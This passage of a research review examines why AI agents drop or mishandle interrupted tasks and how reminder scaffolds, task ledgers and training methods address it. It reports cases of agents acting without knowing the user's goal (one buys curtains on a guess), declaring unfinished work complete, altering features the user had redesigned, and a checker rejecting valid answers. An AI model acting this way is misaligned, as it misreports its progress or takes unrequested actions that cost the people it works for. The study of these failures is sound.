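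The Moto run counts as a complete failure. The agent remembered what the repair required but had lost track of which work the user wanted back. A reminder to continue the task would not have helped, since the agent had already continued it and done the hard part.

Agents don't always make errors when they return to a task. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the model that failed on Click, passed all 66 tests in both sessions of a task from NetworkX, a library for analysing networks. The task was to build a second network from the regions of a drawing and then merge some of those regions. When the agent returned to build the second network, it recorded which original region each part came from, and it kept that record when it returned later to add the merging. Chang and colleagues illustrate the errors with individual cases like these and don't count them, so it's unclear how much of the 11.5-point gap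 each kind of error explains. They built an add-on to address both kinds, which selects each task's history and keeps notes on its progress.

### Returning without the history

In these sessions, the agent keeps its conversation, although the conversation also covers four other tasks and compaction may shorten it. *ContinuityBench* (Gulati, 2026) studies nearly the reverse situation, in which no other task intervenes but the agent stops partway and has to restart from whatever state its environment is in. Depending on the condition, the agent receives a structured summary of the earlier work, that summary plus a full history of its actions, or no account of the work at all.

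Gulati tested GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash this way on three existing benchmarks, which cover customer service, everyday apps and command-line work. Average success fell from 41.7% to 28.0%. That drop is about as large as the gaps above, even though the agent had nothing else to confuse the task with.

The summary alone did better than the summary with the full history in 11 of 18 settings. That difference could easily be due to chance, so it is weak evidence for withholding the history. It does suggest that adding more history doesn't reliably help.

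In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) had a different agent take over unfinished work. They started an agent on 75 coding tasks and stopped it at up to three points in each: after its first edit to the code, after its first test result, and after its first edit following a failed test. This produced 181 unfinished jobs. A second agent then took over each job from the same files, with one of four kinds of information about the earlier work. The table shows how many tasks it solved and the median number of events it needed, where an event is either an action or the result of one.

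| Second agent | Files only | Files and full log | Files and summary | Files and structured notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 46.4%, 99 events | 52.5%, 41 events | 51.4%, 53 events | 50.8%, 55 events |
| Gemma 4 31B | 42.5%, 49 events | 49.2%, 21 events | 44.2%, 33 events | 43.6%, 39 events |
| Devstral Small 2 24B | 34.3%, 175 events | 49.2%, 73 events | 43.6%, 123 events | 44.8%, 125 events |

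A second agent can continue from the files alone, but doing so takes a lot of extra work. The files contain the first agent's edits but not its reasons for them, what it tested, or what failed. The second agent has to find all this out again, and KC and Budathoki call this extra work handoff debt. It was greatest when the first agent had already responded to a failed test. In those cases, a second agent with only the files needed a median of 122 to 191 events, depending on the model.

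Including the full log made the opening prompt about twelve times as long but cut the median number of prompt tokens over the whole job by 50% to 59%, because the agent had less to rediscover. Summaries and structured notes, which list things like the changed files and the last test command, saved a similar share of tokens with a much shorter opening prompt.

The effect on success was less consistent. The log produced statistically significant gains for all three models, but the two kinds of notes produced them only for Devstral. The overall success rates overstate how well the second agents did, because in 61 of the 181 jobs the code already passed the tests and the agents only had to avoid breaking it. In the 110 jobs where the code was simply unfinished, agents with only the files solved 13.6% to 23.6%, and the best kind of information for each model raised this to between 23.6% and 28.2%.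 All three models are small and open-weight, so larger ones might need less help.

These results seem to conflict with those of Chang and colleagues, whose agents did worse despite having a long history available. But the log in KC and Budathoki's experiment covers one task, while the conversation in a switched session covers five. A history may help when it is about the current task and interfere when most of it is about other tasks.

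### When the user changes the request

Sometimes the interruption is about the task itself. In *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026), users interrupted 165 web tasks, such as shopping or finding a route, to add a detail, correct a mistake or drop a condition.

Zou and colleagues removed or distorted details in the original request and used interruptions to restore or correct them, so an agent that was never interrupted worked from bad instructions. Their main result was that success rose with the number of interruptions. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 5.45% of the tasks with no interruptions, 21.21% with one, 36.36% with two and 41.82% with three. These figures measure how well agents use new information, and they can't be compared with a resumption gap. Measuring a resumption gap would require runs in which the agent had the correct request from the start.

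Some of the paper's other figures come closer to measuring the harm from interruption. In the tests that involved adding one detail, the six models completed 105 tasks without receiving the detail, but failed 20 of those same tasks when the user interrupted to provide it. Ordinary variation between runs could explain some of these failures, but apparently a helpful message can also make an agent fail a task it would otherwise have completed.

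Saved work can mislead an agent returning to a task if that work depends on information that is no longer true. In one case, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University and had already entered a starting point on a map site when the user told it to start from a place called Randyland. An agent can fail here by acknowledging the message but leaving the old starting point in the form, so that it reports times for the wrong journey. In the successful run, the agent changed the form and recalculated both routes before answering.

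### An early test with robots

Ali, Allgeuer and colleagues (2024), in *Robots Can Multitask Too*, studied interrupted tasks with much older models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. The models chose actions for a robot with five tabletop jobs, such as sorting fruit from kitchenware and stacking coloured cubes. The researchers switched off the robot's physical controls, so the study tested only the choice of actions. They paused each job halfway and moved the models on to the next, then had them return to finish all five in a second round.

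Success rates ranged from 86% to 100% when the models did each job alone, and from 14% to 78% when the jobs were interrupted. Adding memory modules, which recorded past actions and picked out the objects that mattered for the current job, raised the interrupted rates to between 80% and 100%.

Ali and colleagues also had the models do all five jobs in a single conversation, finishing each before starting the next. Without the memory modules, GPT-3.5 averaged 46% this way and 51% with interruptions, so leaving jobs half-done doesn't seem to have been its main problem. Having all five in one conversation was enough to cause trouble. Llama 3 averaged 49% without interruptions and only 20% with them, so interruptions hurt its performance a great deal.

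The newer coding benchmark has no session in which the agent finishes the four other tasks before it begins the main one. Some of the 11.5-point loss might therefore come just from the amount of other work in the conversation, and an agent that never left a task unfinished could lose those points too.

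## Why do agents drop work they have begun, and are open-weight models worse?

Researchers have offered at least six explanations for why agents leave work undone: other tasks fill the context, compaction removes pending items, the agent wrongly concludes that a task is finished, it focuses on one step and loses track of the overall goal, recent text influences it more than earlier requests, and models are trained on single tasks with one endpoint. These explanations overlap, and several rest only on reading logs and naming a likely cause. The better evidence comes from the few experiments that change a suspected cause and observe the effect.

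### Other tasks in the context

If the history of other tasks hurts a returning agent, hiding that history should help only when there are other tasks. Chang and colleagues tested this in OpenCode with the part of their add-on that selects each task's history. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's success rose from 31.5% to 42.5% in switched sessions but barely changed in uninterrupted ones (46.5% to 45.5%). GLM-5.3's success rose less in switched sessions, from 43.0% to 46.5%, and also barely changed in uninterrupted ones (49.0% to 49.5%).

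DeepSeek's gain of 22 tasks out of 200 is good causal evidence that the history of other tasks does harm. GLM-5.3's gain of only seven tasks could be chance. The experiment doesn't show how the history causes harm, because the add-on makes the context both shorter and less confusing.

The add-on also changes compaction by instructing the model that writes the summary to keep the goals, progress and unfinished work of every task, including suspended ones. Ordinary summaries can leave out pending items, so some of DeepSeek's gain may come from better summaries. Chang and colleagues didn't vary compaction on its own, so it's unclear how much of the loss compaction causes.

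An agent can also lose track of its work by failing to write something down. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) let Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, set its own tasks. The agent's conversation disappeared at the end of each run, and only what it had saved to a file carried over to the next. Sometimes it forgot to record that it had finished a task, so it set itself the same task again. Sometimes it saved the result but not the task, which had the same effect. Telling it to save the task, the action and the outcome together produced the most varied tasks. The agent adjusted its choices when a user gave feedback, but it didn't save the feedback, so the adjustment didn't last. This is a qualitative study of one model, without counts, so it can't show how common the problem is.

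### Concluding too early that a task is finished

The opposite mistake is to treat an unfinished task as done. In *TaskGen*, Tan, Saroj and colleagues (2024) describe a scaffold that splits a task into subtasks and keeps a list of the completed ones. When they tested it on text adventure games with several objectives, they noticed that the agent sometimes treated an unfinished objective as complete.

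This is a single remark in an appendix, and the agent still earned 96% of the points when the game spelled out its goals and rewarded progress often. Tan and colleagues suggest having a rule-based program follow the plan step by step, but they didn't test this in the games. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made much the same error more recently in the Click repair, when it decided at the start that the existing code already met the first request.

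Nobody in these studies corrected the agent's belief to see whether it would then finish the work, so the evidence is only observational. If the explanation is right, though, a list of pending tasks won't help much when the agent itself ticks off the items.

### Getting stuck on one step

In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) study goal drift, which they define as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall goal. Each action can look reasonable on its own. In one example, an agent has to identify an actress as one step towards answering a question. Its first search finds her, but the agent then runs three more searches about the same film instead of moving on. In another, a checking agent keeps rejecting answers that already satisfy the task, because its job is to approve only answers that are beyond doubt.

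To counter this, Shen and colleagues had a second model watch a search agent and step in when the agent seemed off track. The search agent used Qwen2.5-7B and the supervisor used Qwen3-8B. On seven sets of questions, the agent's average F1 score was 42.7 without supervision. An untrained supervisor raised it by 1.8 points. After reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outcomes, the supervisor raised it by 6.7 points while stepping in less than once per question. The agent took slightly fewer turns than it did without supervision, so it didn't improve just by searching for longer.

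The timing of the help seems to matter. Among supervisors that Shen and colleagues trained in the same way, those that planned beforehand raised the score by about 3.2 points, and those that checked the answer afterwards raised it by about 2.2. But in a system of five cooperating agents, an untrained supervisor that stepped in at every handoff lowered the score by 7.1 points and increased the number of turns from 9.2 to 24.1.

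These gains are only indirect evidence that drift was the problem. The supervisor was a newer and stronger model, and its training rewarded better answers whether or not it reduced drift, so it may have helped by suggesting better searches. An agent with several errands could plausibly drift in the same way, by working on one awkward receipt and neglecting the rest of the list, but the experiment didn't test this because each run had only one question.

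### Acting without a task

Shi and colleagues observed that some models start with the newest task and neglect earlier ones, which suggests that recent text influences them more than earlier requests do. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, tested how much a request matters more directly, by removing it at 400 points in partly finished runs. The runs came from three text-based simulations: ALFWorld (household chores), ScienceWorld (school science experiments) and WebShop (online shopping).

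Liu and colleagues replaced the task description with "xxxx" but kept the earlier actions, the current observation and the available actions. They asked five models for the next step, ten times at each point, and told the models they could ask the user a question instead. The table shows how often each model acted instead of asking.

| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
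| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.3% | 36.7% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 72.8% | 41.9% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 88.0% | 92.3% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.5% | 91.8% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.5% | 91.6% | 92.1% |

The models were generally more likely to act when the context suggested an obvious next step, such as when the agent had picked up a phone and was standing at a closed safe. In ALFWorld, GPT-5.6 Sol acted 99.7% of the time in situations like this, but only 28.9% of the time when it still had to choose something, such as where to take an object. The two groups contain different situations, so this comparison is observational.

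Models often acknowledged that the task was missing but acted anyway. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acted in 960 of its 1,000 WebShop responses and acknowledged in 920 of those that the requirements were missing. In one case, Qwen3.5-Plus had already selected grey curtains. It noted that it didn't know the user's goal, reasoned that grey must be a requirement ("otherwise why click it?"), and bought them.

Going ahead is sometimes reasonable, because earlier actions are a clue to the goal. An agent holding a phone in front of a safe may well be right to open the safe, and doing so is easy to undo, though a purchase would be harder to reverse.

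Liu and colleagues also measured how much guessing reduces success over whole runs. They damaged the task descriptions, for example by removing the colours from a rule about which box to use above and below 150°C. The agent could get the full description by asking for the missing requirement. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 84.0% of the ScienceWorld tasks with the full description but 52.0% with a damaged one. It never asked in 59 of the 62 cases where it succeeded with the full description but failed with the damaged one. Across all five models and three simulations, the agent asked no questions in 82.2% of the runs with a damaged description. Some of the damage was mild, however. In ALFWorld, where "put a kettle in the shelf" became "kettle shelf", GPT-5.6 Sol's success fell only from 94.7% to 90.0%.

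These experiments are good evidence that the surrounding context can keep an agent working without a usable request. They don't show that recency is the reason, since Liu and colleagues didn't move the request elsewhere in the prompt. Each run also had only one task. In a run with several, the same tendency could keep an agent entering receipts when it should return to the toner.

### What fine-tuning changes

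Liu and colleagues suspected that the habit comes partly from fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on chosen examples. The model learns to predict the recorded response. If the agent in the recording is holding a book beside a shelf and then puts the book on the shelf, the model can predict that action from the task or from the pattern of earlier actions. Both methods predict the recording equally well, so training on it doesn't particularly favor using the task.

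Liu and colleagues fine-tuned seven open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on runs that included complete task descriptions. They tracked how this changed the models' attention, the weight that a model gives to each earlier token as it produces a new one. They measured the average weight that a token of the task description received while the model produced its response. Over 800 training steps, this average fell overall, while attention to the current observation rose. In 20 of the 21 combinations of model and simulation, most of the model's attention heads (the components that assign these weights) gave the task description less weight at the end of training than at the start.

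Later tokens can carry information about the task, so lower attention to it doesn't prove that it has less influence. The researchers therefore also tested behaviour. In 458 cases, they kept the context but swapped in a new task for which the recorded action was wrong. For instance, if the recorded action was to select a blue product, the new task might call for a red one. The table shows how often each model still chose the recorded action in ALFWorld, where the problem was worst by the end of training.

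| Model | Before fine-tuning | After 20 steps | After 800 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 6.0% | 14.0% | 55.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.6% | 11.1% | 42.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.2% | 8.4% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.4% | 6.6% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.0% | 2.1% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.1% | 5.7% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.6% | 3.5% | 14.3% |

The early rise may be misleading. A response without a valid action counts as not repeating the recorded one, so a model could score higher just by learning the right format. Most of the rise comes after step 20, however, and learning the format probably explains less of that part.

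The checkpoints differ only in fine-tuning, so this is causal evidence that this kind of training makes these models less responsive to the task. It doesn't show that the fall in attention is the reason, because the researchers measured attention and behaviour on different cases. It is also weak evidence about frontier models, whose developers use far more varied training. Liu and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, but only on Qwen3-4B. After that training, the model repeated the recorded action more often in all three simulations, with the sharpest rise in WebShop (from 10.0% to 34.8%).

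They also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on responses that began by restating the task, to check whether this would prevent the problem. As training went on, the model's attention to the task still fell and it still repeated more of the wrong actions. In one case, it wrote "put two cellphone in safe" and then put the phone in a drawer. This is a bad sign for reminders, since an agent can apparently restate the right task and still not act on it.

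### Tying actions back to the task

As a remedy, Liu and colleagues propose a training objective called Task-Perturbed Negative Log-Likelihood (TPNLL). Negative log-likelihood is the usual loss in fine-tuning, and it is higher when the model finds the recorded response less likely. TPNLL calculates this loss twice for each example, once with the real task and once with a similar but different task in its place. The rest of the context and the response stay the same. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it then takes the ratio

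*r* = loss with the swapped task / loss with the real task

A high ratio means that the response depends heavily on having the right task. If *r*₀ is the ratio for the same example before fine-tuning, the penalty is

0.3 × max(0, log *r*₀ − log *r*)

averaged over the examples in each batch and added to the ordinary loss.

Suppose the losses start at 1.5 with the swapped task and 1.0 with the real one, so *r*₀ is 1.5. After some training they fall to 0.22 and 0.20. The model now predicts the response much better, but almost equally well with the swapped task, and *r* has dropped to 1.1. The penalty is 0.3 × (log 1.5 − log 1.1), or about 0.09. If the ratio had stayed at 1.5 or risen, there would be no penalty.

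Liu and colleagues tested TPNLL on types of task absent from training. They trained each model three times with each method, and the table gives the average success rates, first for ordinary fine-tuning and then for TPNLL.

| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.9% → 59.4% | 25.4% → 32.3% | 47.3% → 51.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57.9% → 65.1% | 32.4% → 37.0% | 50.9% → 55.9% |
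| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.4% → 29.9% | 30.2% → 33.2% | 53.9% → 57.2% |

Each model gains between 3 and 6 points on average. Some individual gains are small compared with the variation between training runs, but all nine are in the same direction.

When the researchers swapped in random tasks instead of similar ones, Qwen3-8B scored 24.7% in ScienceWorld, about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning. They suggest that a random task is often so unrelated that the model already gives the response a low probability, so it learns little from the contrast. Three other forms of the penalty, which didn't use each example's starting ratio, all did worse on average than TPNLL, and for Qwen3-14B they did worse than ordinary fine-tuning.

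TPNLL made Qwen3-8B repeat fewer wrong actions, and a version for reinforcement learning did the same for Qwen3-4B. In WebShop, Qwen3-4B repeated the wrong action 34.8% of the time without this version and 28.4% with it, still above the 10.0% measured before any of this training.

### Training on one task at a time

A broader explanation is that developers train models to solve one task from start to finish, so the models never learn to keep several going. Nachkov and colleagues favour this view, arguing that nobody trained their Qwen agent to choose tasks or decide what to save for later. They also point out that the tasks it chose look like common programming exercises, such as writing a calculator, a password generator and several programs that check for perfect or square numbers. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by training a model differently.

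Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *A Benchmark for Instruction Interruption*, did try such training on a very small scale. He gave models with 1 to 3 billion parameters a series of simple questions, such as the square root of 110 or the English for "Bonjour". The software cut off each response after a set number of tokens, usually no more than 100, and moved on to the next question. He instructed the models to answer earlier unfinished questions as well as the current one.

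The models rarely went back to the earlier questions, though those with 3 billion parameters went back much more often than those with 1 billion. Accuracy improved when the models had more tokens before each interruption, so part of the problem was that they had too few tokens to finish.

Sawtell-Rickson then trained Llama-3.2-1B, the best of the smallest models, with reinforcement learning. After 200 steps, it was more likely to return to earlier questions, but it wasn't significantly more accurate. Around step 210, training collapsed and the model began repeating itself.

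This was one training run on one tiny model, by a researcher short of computer memory, so the failure is weak evidence of what a well-funded developer could achieve. It does suggest that returning to a task and completing it are separate skills, and that training can improve the first without the second. Counting only how often the model went back would have made the training look successful.

### Are open-weight models worse?

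Shi and colleagues report that small open-weight models neglect tasks more often. These are the models that people can most easily run on their own computers, so their failures could give all open-weight models a bad reputation.

Publishing a model's weights doesn't change how the model behaves. If open-weight models are worse, the cause must be something that tends to accompany openness, such as smaller size, different training or a weaker scaffold.

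Average scores can hide differences in model size and the overlap between open and closed models. The six models that Shi and colleagues list as closed average 30.6 overall, compared with 14 for the thirteen they list as open. However, six of the thirteen have fewer than 20 billion parameters, and the best open model, DeepSeek-V3.1, outscores two of the closed ones. One of those two, Kimi-K2, arguably belongs in the open group because its developer published the weights in 2025.

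Size, too, is only part of the explanation. Qwen3 scored almost the same with 32 billion parameters (19.1) as with 14 billion (18.8), and the 70-billion-parameter Llama models did worse than much smaller Qwen ones. Model family also made a large difference in Liu and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment. In ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B repeated the wrong action three times as often as Qwen3-8B, which is about the same size.

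Comparing large, recent models avoids much of the problem with size. Chang and colleagues tested three models from families known for open weights (DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3) and four from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models are grouped here by family because the paper doesn't give each model's licence, and a company can publish one model's weights and withhold another's. The averages are calculated from the paper's results for individual models.

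| | Three models from open-weight families | Four closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Success, uninterrupted | 47.8% | 44.1% |
| Success, switched | 36.3% | 32.6% |
| Resumption gap | 11.5 points | 11.5 points |
| Average share of successes lost | 24% | 26% |

The identical gaps are partly luck. Without GLM-5.3, the open-weight average would be 14.3 points, and without Gemini 3.7 Flash, the closed average would be 13.2. Seven models are too few to rule out a modest difference, but these results give no reason to expect open-weight models to be worse at resuming a task.

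The comparison has other weaknesses. Three of the closed models ran at medium reasoning effort, while the open-weight models ran at the highest setting available, which may have favoured them. The scaffolds also differed. The closed models and Kimi K3 each ran in their own developer's software, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3 both ran in OpenCode. Those two had the largest and smallest gaps of the seven models, so the scaffold can't explain the difference between them.

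The evidence of a difference is stronger when agents have to start tasks without prompting. In Zhu and colleagues' test with 20 computing jobs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 left many jobs untouched, while Claude Opus 5 took on all of them. GLM-5.3 had the smallest resumption gap in Chang and colleagues' test, but agents in that test never had to remember that a task was waiting. Not all open-weight models neglect jobs consistently, since Kimi K3 finished every job in two of its three longer runs.

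The scaffold may matter more than any of this. Hiding other tasks' history cut DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's resumption gap from 15.0 points to 3.0 without changing the model. That 12-point reduction is larger than the 9-point difference between the best and worst of the seven original configurations.

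## How does a reminder scaffold work?

A reminder scaffold keeps a list of unfinished tasks, called the task ledger, and copies parts of it into the context when the agent might otherwise overlook those tasks. It adds text to the context, unlike hiding the history of other tasks, which removes distracting text.

### The steps

Real scaffolds often leave some of these steps out, but a complete one for an agent with several errands might work like this:

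```
when the user assigns a task:
    record it with its next step, condition, deadline and status

when the user changes or cancels a task:
    edit or remove its item

before each call to the model:
    mark a waiting item "ready" if its condition now holds
    if a reminder is due:
        choose which items to show
        put their text at the end of the context

after each action:
    update the next step and status of the item it belongs to
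    remove the item if the task is finished

when the model tries to end the run:
    if an item is ready: show it and run the model again
    if every item is waiting: pause until one is ready, then do the same
    if the ledger is empty: end the run
```

Either the agent or the scaffold can do the recording and updating. The agent is better at working out what a task involves, but ordinary code is more reliable for things like checking a clock.

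The scaffold also has to tell ready items from waiting ones. Otherwise, if an agent finished its other work at 3:30 p.m., the scaffold would keep running the model until 4 p.m. with nothing for it to do.

### Three errands in one afternoon

Suppose the office worker hands over the toner, the receipts and the agenda at 2 p.m. The scaffold sends a reminder when a waiting item becomes ready and when the agent tries to finish with work left. It starts with this ledger:

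```
14:00
1 | Toner: order one if under $60 | next: ask supplier the price | ready
2 | Expenses: enter 40 receipts, taxis separately | next: receipt 1 | ready
3 | Agenda: email tomorrow's agenda to team | next: send it | waiting for 16:00
```

The agent emails the supplier and starts on the receipts. Only the first item changes:

```
14:02
1 | Toner: order one if under $60 | next: read reply | waiting for supplier
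2 | Expenses: enter 40 receipts, taxis separately | next: receipt 1 | ready
3 | Agenda: email tomorrow's agenda to team | next: send it | waiting for 16:00
```

The supplier's reply arrives after the agent has entered 17 receipts. The scaffold marks the toner item as ready and puts it at the end of the context.

```
14:45
1 | Toner: order one if under $60 | next: read reply | ready
2 | Expenses: enter 40 receipts, taxis separately | next: receipt 18 | ready
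3 | Agenda: email tomorrow's agenda to team | next: send it | waiting for 16:00
```

The price is $54, so the agent orders a cartridge and the scaffold removes the item. At 4 p.m. the agent has entered 31 receipts, and the scaffold reminds it about the agenda:

```
16:00
2 | Expenses: enter 40 receipts, taxis separately | next: receipt 32 | ready
3 | Agenda: email tomorrow's agenda to team | next: send it | ready
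```

The agent sends the email and goes back to the receipts. At 4:20 it writes that the expense report is finished, but one item is left:

```
16:20
2 | Expenses: enter 40 receipts, taxis separately | next: receipt 40 | ready
```

The scaffold shows this line and runs the model again. The agent enters the last receipt, the ledger is empty, and the run ends.

### Bad items

The scaffold depends on an accurate ledger. An item is *stale* when it no longer matches the facts. If the second item still read "next: receipt 1" at 4 p.m. and the agent had lost its earlier context in a compaction, it might enter 31 receipts a second time. If at 3:30 the user cancelled tomorrow's meeting and nothing removed the third item, the agent would still send out the agenda.

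A *vague* item leaves out something the agent needs. "Sort out toner" doesn't include the $60 limit, so an agent that had lost the original message might well order a $75 cartridge. "Send the agenda later" doesn't give a time for the scaffold to check, so the scaffold would never send a timed reminder.

If the scaffold *never retires* a finished item, it keeps reminding the agent to do work it has already done. If the toner is still on the list at 4 p.m., the next reminder could lead the agent to order it again. The final check would also keep finding an open item, so the run might never finish.

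*Agent keeps checking on old tasks*, a thread on the user forum of Replit (a service for building apps with an AI agent), describes a similar problem. One user complained that the agent kept leaving its current task to verify tasks 1 to 6, even though the user had told it to mark them complete and the task board showed them as complete. The agent also changed features that the user had redesigned in later tasks, so the user paid for the unwanted work and again to have it fixed. Another user reported that the agent would abandon a series of tasks halfway through to return to tasks 1 to 3, which had been redundant for months.

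Starting a new chat seemed to help the first user, possibly because it cleared the old tasks from the context, which ticking them off on a board wouldn't do. But nobody in the thread established the cause, and two complaints are too few to show how common the problem is.

### What triggers a reminder

A reminder can come from the agent itself, from the scaffold at fixed intervals, from an event, or from a check that runs when the agent tries to finish. In the example above, these would bring up the toner and the agenda at different times:

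| Trigger | Supplier's reply (2:45) | Agenda (4:00) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent consults its own list | Whenever it next thinks to look | Whenever it next thinks to look |
| Scaffold, every five turns | Within five turns, if the agent then checks its inbox | Within five turns, if the agent then checks the time |
| Event | As soon as the reply arrives | At 4:00 |
| Check at the end | About 4:20 | About 4:20 |

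Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has used all four. According to Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026), it launched with a tool, TodoWrite, that let the model write a to-do list at the start of a job and tick off items as it went. Anthropic's *Todo Lists*, an earlier guide for developers, explains that each call to TodoWrite rewrites the whole list. Each item has a description, a label shown during the work, and a status (pending, in progress or completed). The agent makes a list when a job needs three or more distinct actions or when the user gives it several tasks.

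Other developers have copied the design. In *Spring AI Agentic Patterns (Part 3)*, Tzolov (2026) describes a version for Spring AI, a Java toolkit. This version allows only one item to be in progress at a time so that the agent doesn't divide its effort. Tzolov promises "agents that never skip steps" but reports no tests.

An agent can forget to look at a list it maintains. Anthropic often saw Claude lose track of what it had to do even with a list, so Anthropic added a reminder every five turns. The reminders work even if the agent has forgotten the list, but they come whether or not anything has changed. In the errands example, most of them would arrive while the agent was still working through the receipts and had nothing else to do yet.

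The reminders became a problem as the models improved. Seeing the list again made Claude treat it as fixed, even when it should have changed the plan. Anthropic also wanted subagents (helper agents with their own contexts) to share a list. It replaced TodoWrite with a set of Task tools, which it says change one item at a time. An item can now have an owner and can block another item until the first is done.

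Both versions suit a single job with many steps better than a set of errands. An item can wait for another item, but neither format has a field for a time or an outside event. The agent could write "at 4 p.m." in an item's description, but that wouldn't start the model at 4 p.m.

For events, Claude Code has a separate tool called Monitor. The agent starts a background script that watches something, such as a log file, and receives each line of the script's output as it appears. A watch lasts five minutes by default and thirty at most. When it expires, the agent gets one notice and can start it again. The toner supplier took 43 minutes to reply, so the agent would have had to renew its watch at least once. Event triggers avoid needless reminders, but they cover only the events that someone has set a watch for.

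Developers can also attach their own code, called a hook, to points in a run. Anthropic lists hooks that run when the agent creates or completes an item, when it tries to stop, and just before compaction. A developer could use the hook before compaction to save the ledger so that it isn't lost.

A check at the end deals most directly with agents that declare a job done too early. In Anthropic's Claude Code, the user can set a condition with the /goal command, and a model checks after each turn whether it holds. If it doesn't, Claude Code starts another turn instead of handing control back to the user. The goal also ends if the checking model judges it impossible or if the run hits an error the user has to fix.

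The quality of such a check depends on what the model doing it can see. One of Anthropic's example hooks prompts a model to "Check if all tasks are complete". If that model sees only the agent's own account, it might accept the agent's claim to have entered forty receipts. Anthropic also offers an experimental kind of hook that starts a subagent with tools for reading files, which could open the expense report and count the receipts.

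A check that blocks the agent from stopping can keep it running indefinitely. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* recommends measurable conditions, such as a number of passing tests, along with a limit like "stop after 5 tries". Anthropic also provides a marker that shows when the agent is already continuing because it was blocked earlier, so that developers who write their own check can avoid an endless loop.

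### A to-do list for robots

In *Uni-LaViRA* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the agent is shown its list at every step. The system steers robots and drones, mostly in simulation, towards a goal described in words. A planning model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) chooses a direction based on the surroundings, a second model chooses a destination, and ordinary software moves the robot there.

When given long directions, an earlier version of the system lost track of which parts it had already followed and often stopped at the first landmark that matched. Ding and colleagues therefore had the planning model turn the directions into a list. For example, "Pass the sofa, turn left at the kitchen and stop by the bed" might become three items. Each item has a description, a status and a result, which is the observation that shows the robot has completed the item.

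At every step, the model reads the list, updates it, and then decides what to do next. It can mark an item as completed, reword it, add one or remove one. If it marks an item as completed without giving a result, the software changes the item back to pending. This helps prevent the model from marking items as completed too early, though software can detect a missing result much more easily than a wrong one.

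The researchers then removed the list to see how much it helped, and did the same with a second feature, backtracking. In backtracking, the robot returns to an earlier point and the model chooses again after seeing pictures from the failed route. The table gives success rates for two sets of indoor routes and the average across all six benchmarks. In one of the six, success means answering questions correctly instead of reaching a goal.

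| Version | R2R (29-word directions) | RxR (120-word directions) | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| List and backtracking | 60.7% | 51.3% | 57.4% |
| Backtracking only | 49.3% | 44.7% | 51.3% |
| List only | 50.0% | 44.3% | 51.2% |
| Neither | 49.0% | 40.0% | 48.6% |

The list added about 6 points on average when the agent could also backtrack, but less than 3 when it couldn't. On R2R, it added 11.4 points with backtracking and only 1 without. Ding and colleagues suggest that without backtracking, the list commits the agent to a plan it can't correct. That's plausible, although some of the smaller differences could be chance, since each figure comes from three runs of 100 routes and the runs varied by several points.

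The list was originally meant to help the agent keep track of long directions. If that were its main benefit, it should have helped more on RxR than on R2R, but with backtracking on, it helped less (6.6 points on RxR against 11.4 on R2R).

The list also did not eliminate early stopping. Across 1,800 runs of the full system, stopping early at the wrong place was still the most common failure, accounting for 46% of all failures. In these cases, the model had misread the directions, chosen the wrong landmark, or accepted a wrong identification from the second model.

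### Notes that survive a reset

CORAL, the system in *Don't Lose the Thread* (Zhu, Liang and colleagues, 2026), leaves the timing entirely to the agent. (This is a different team from the Zhu and colleagues who made *AOS-Bench*.) CORAL is for research questions that take many web searches, and it gives the agent two extra tools.

The first tool saves notes, which include the overall objective, a list of sub-tasks marked pending, completed or failed, and a set of verified facts with their sources. The second tool clears the conversation. Afterwards the context contains only the standing instructions, the user's question, the saved notes, a short description of what to do next, and an instruction to trust the notes and not repeat completed work. This is similar to compaction, except that the agent decides when it happens and writes the notes as it works.

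Zhu and colleagues first tried CORAL by describing the tools in the prompt. They then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to use them. Claude Sonnet 4 produced 2,932 runs on made-up research questions, and the researchers added 241 runs on mathematics. They split each run wherever Claude had cleared the conversation and used each piece, or episode, as a separate training example. This trained the small model to start from a question and a set of notes, as it would have to after a real reset.

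The training data included the 44% of Claude's research runs that ended in a wrong answer, on the grounds that an agent can plan well and take good notes but still make a mistake at the last step. Training on all the data gave 41.6% accuracy, compared with 39.3% for training on only the correct runs and mathematics. This difference is small compared with the variation between test runs.

Reinforcement learning came next. The model answered each practice question eight times. A run's reward *R* was a score for using the tools in a valid format multiplied by a score for the right answer, so a correct answer earned nothing if the format was wrong. Every episode in a run received that run's reward, and training strengthened or weakened the behaviour in an episode according to its advantage:

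advantage = (*R* − mean reward) / standard deviation of rewards

Training calculates the mean and standard deviation from the rewards of all episodes for the same question. Suppose there are only two runs, a correct one with three episodes and an incorrect one with one. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so the mean is 0.75. All three episodes of the correct run have above-average rewards, so training reinforces them all, even if one of them led to a dead end. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and chose the method for its simplicity.

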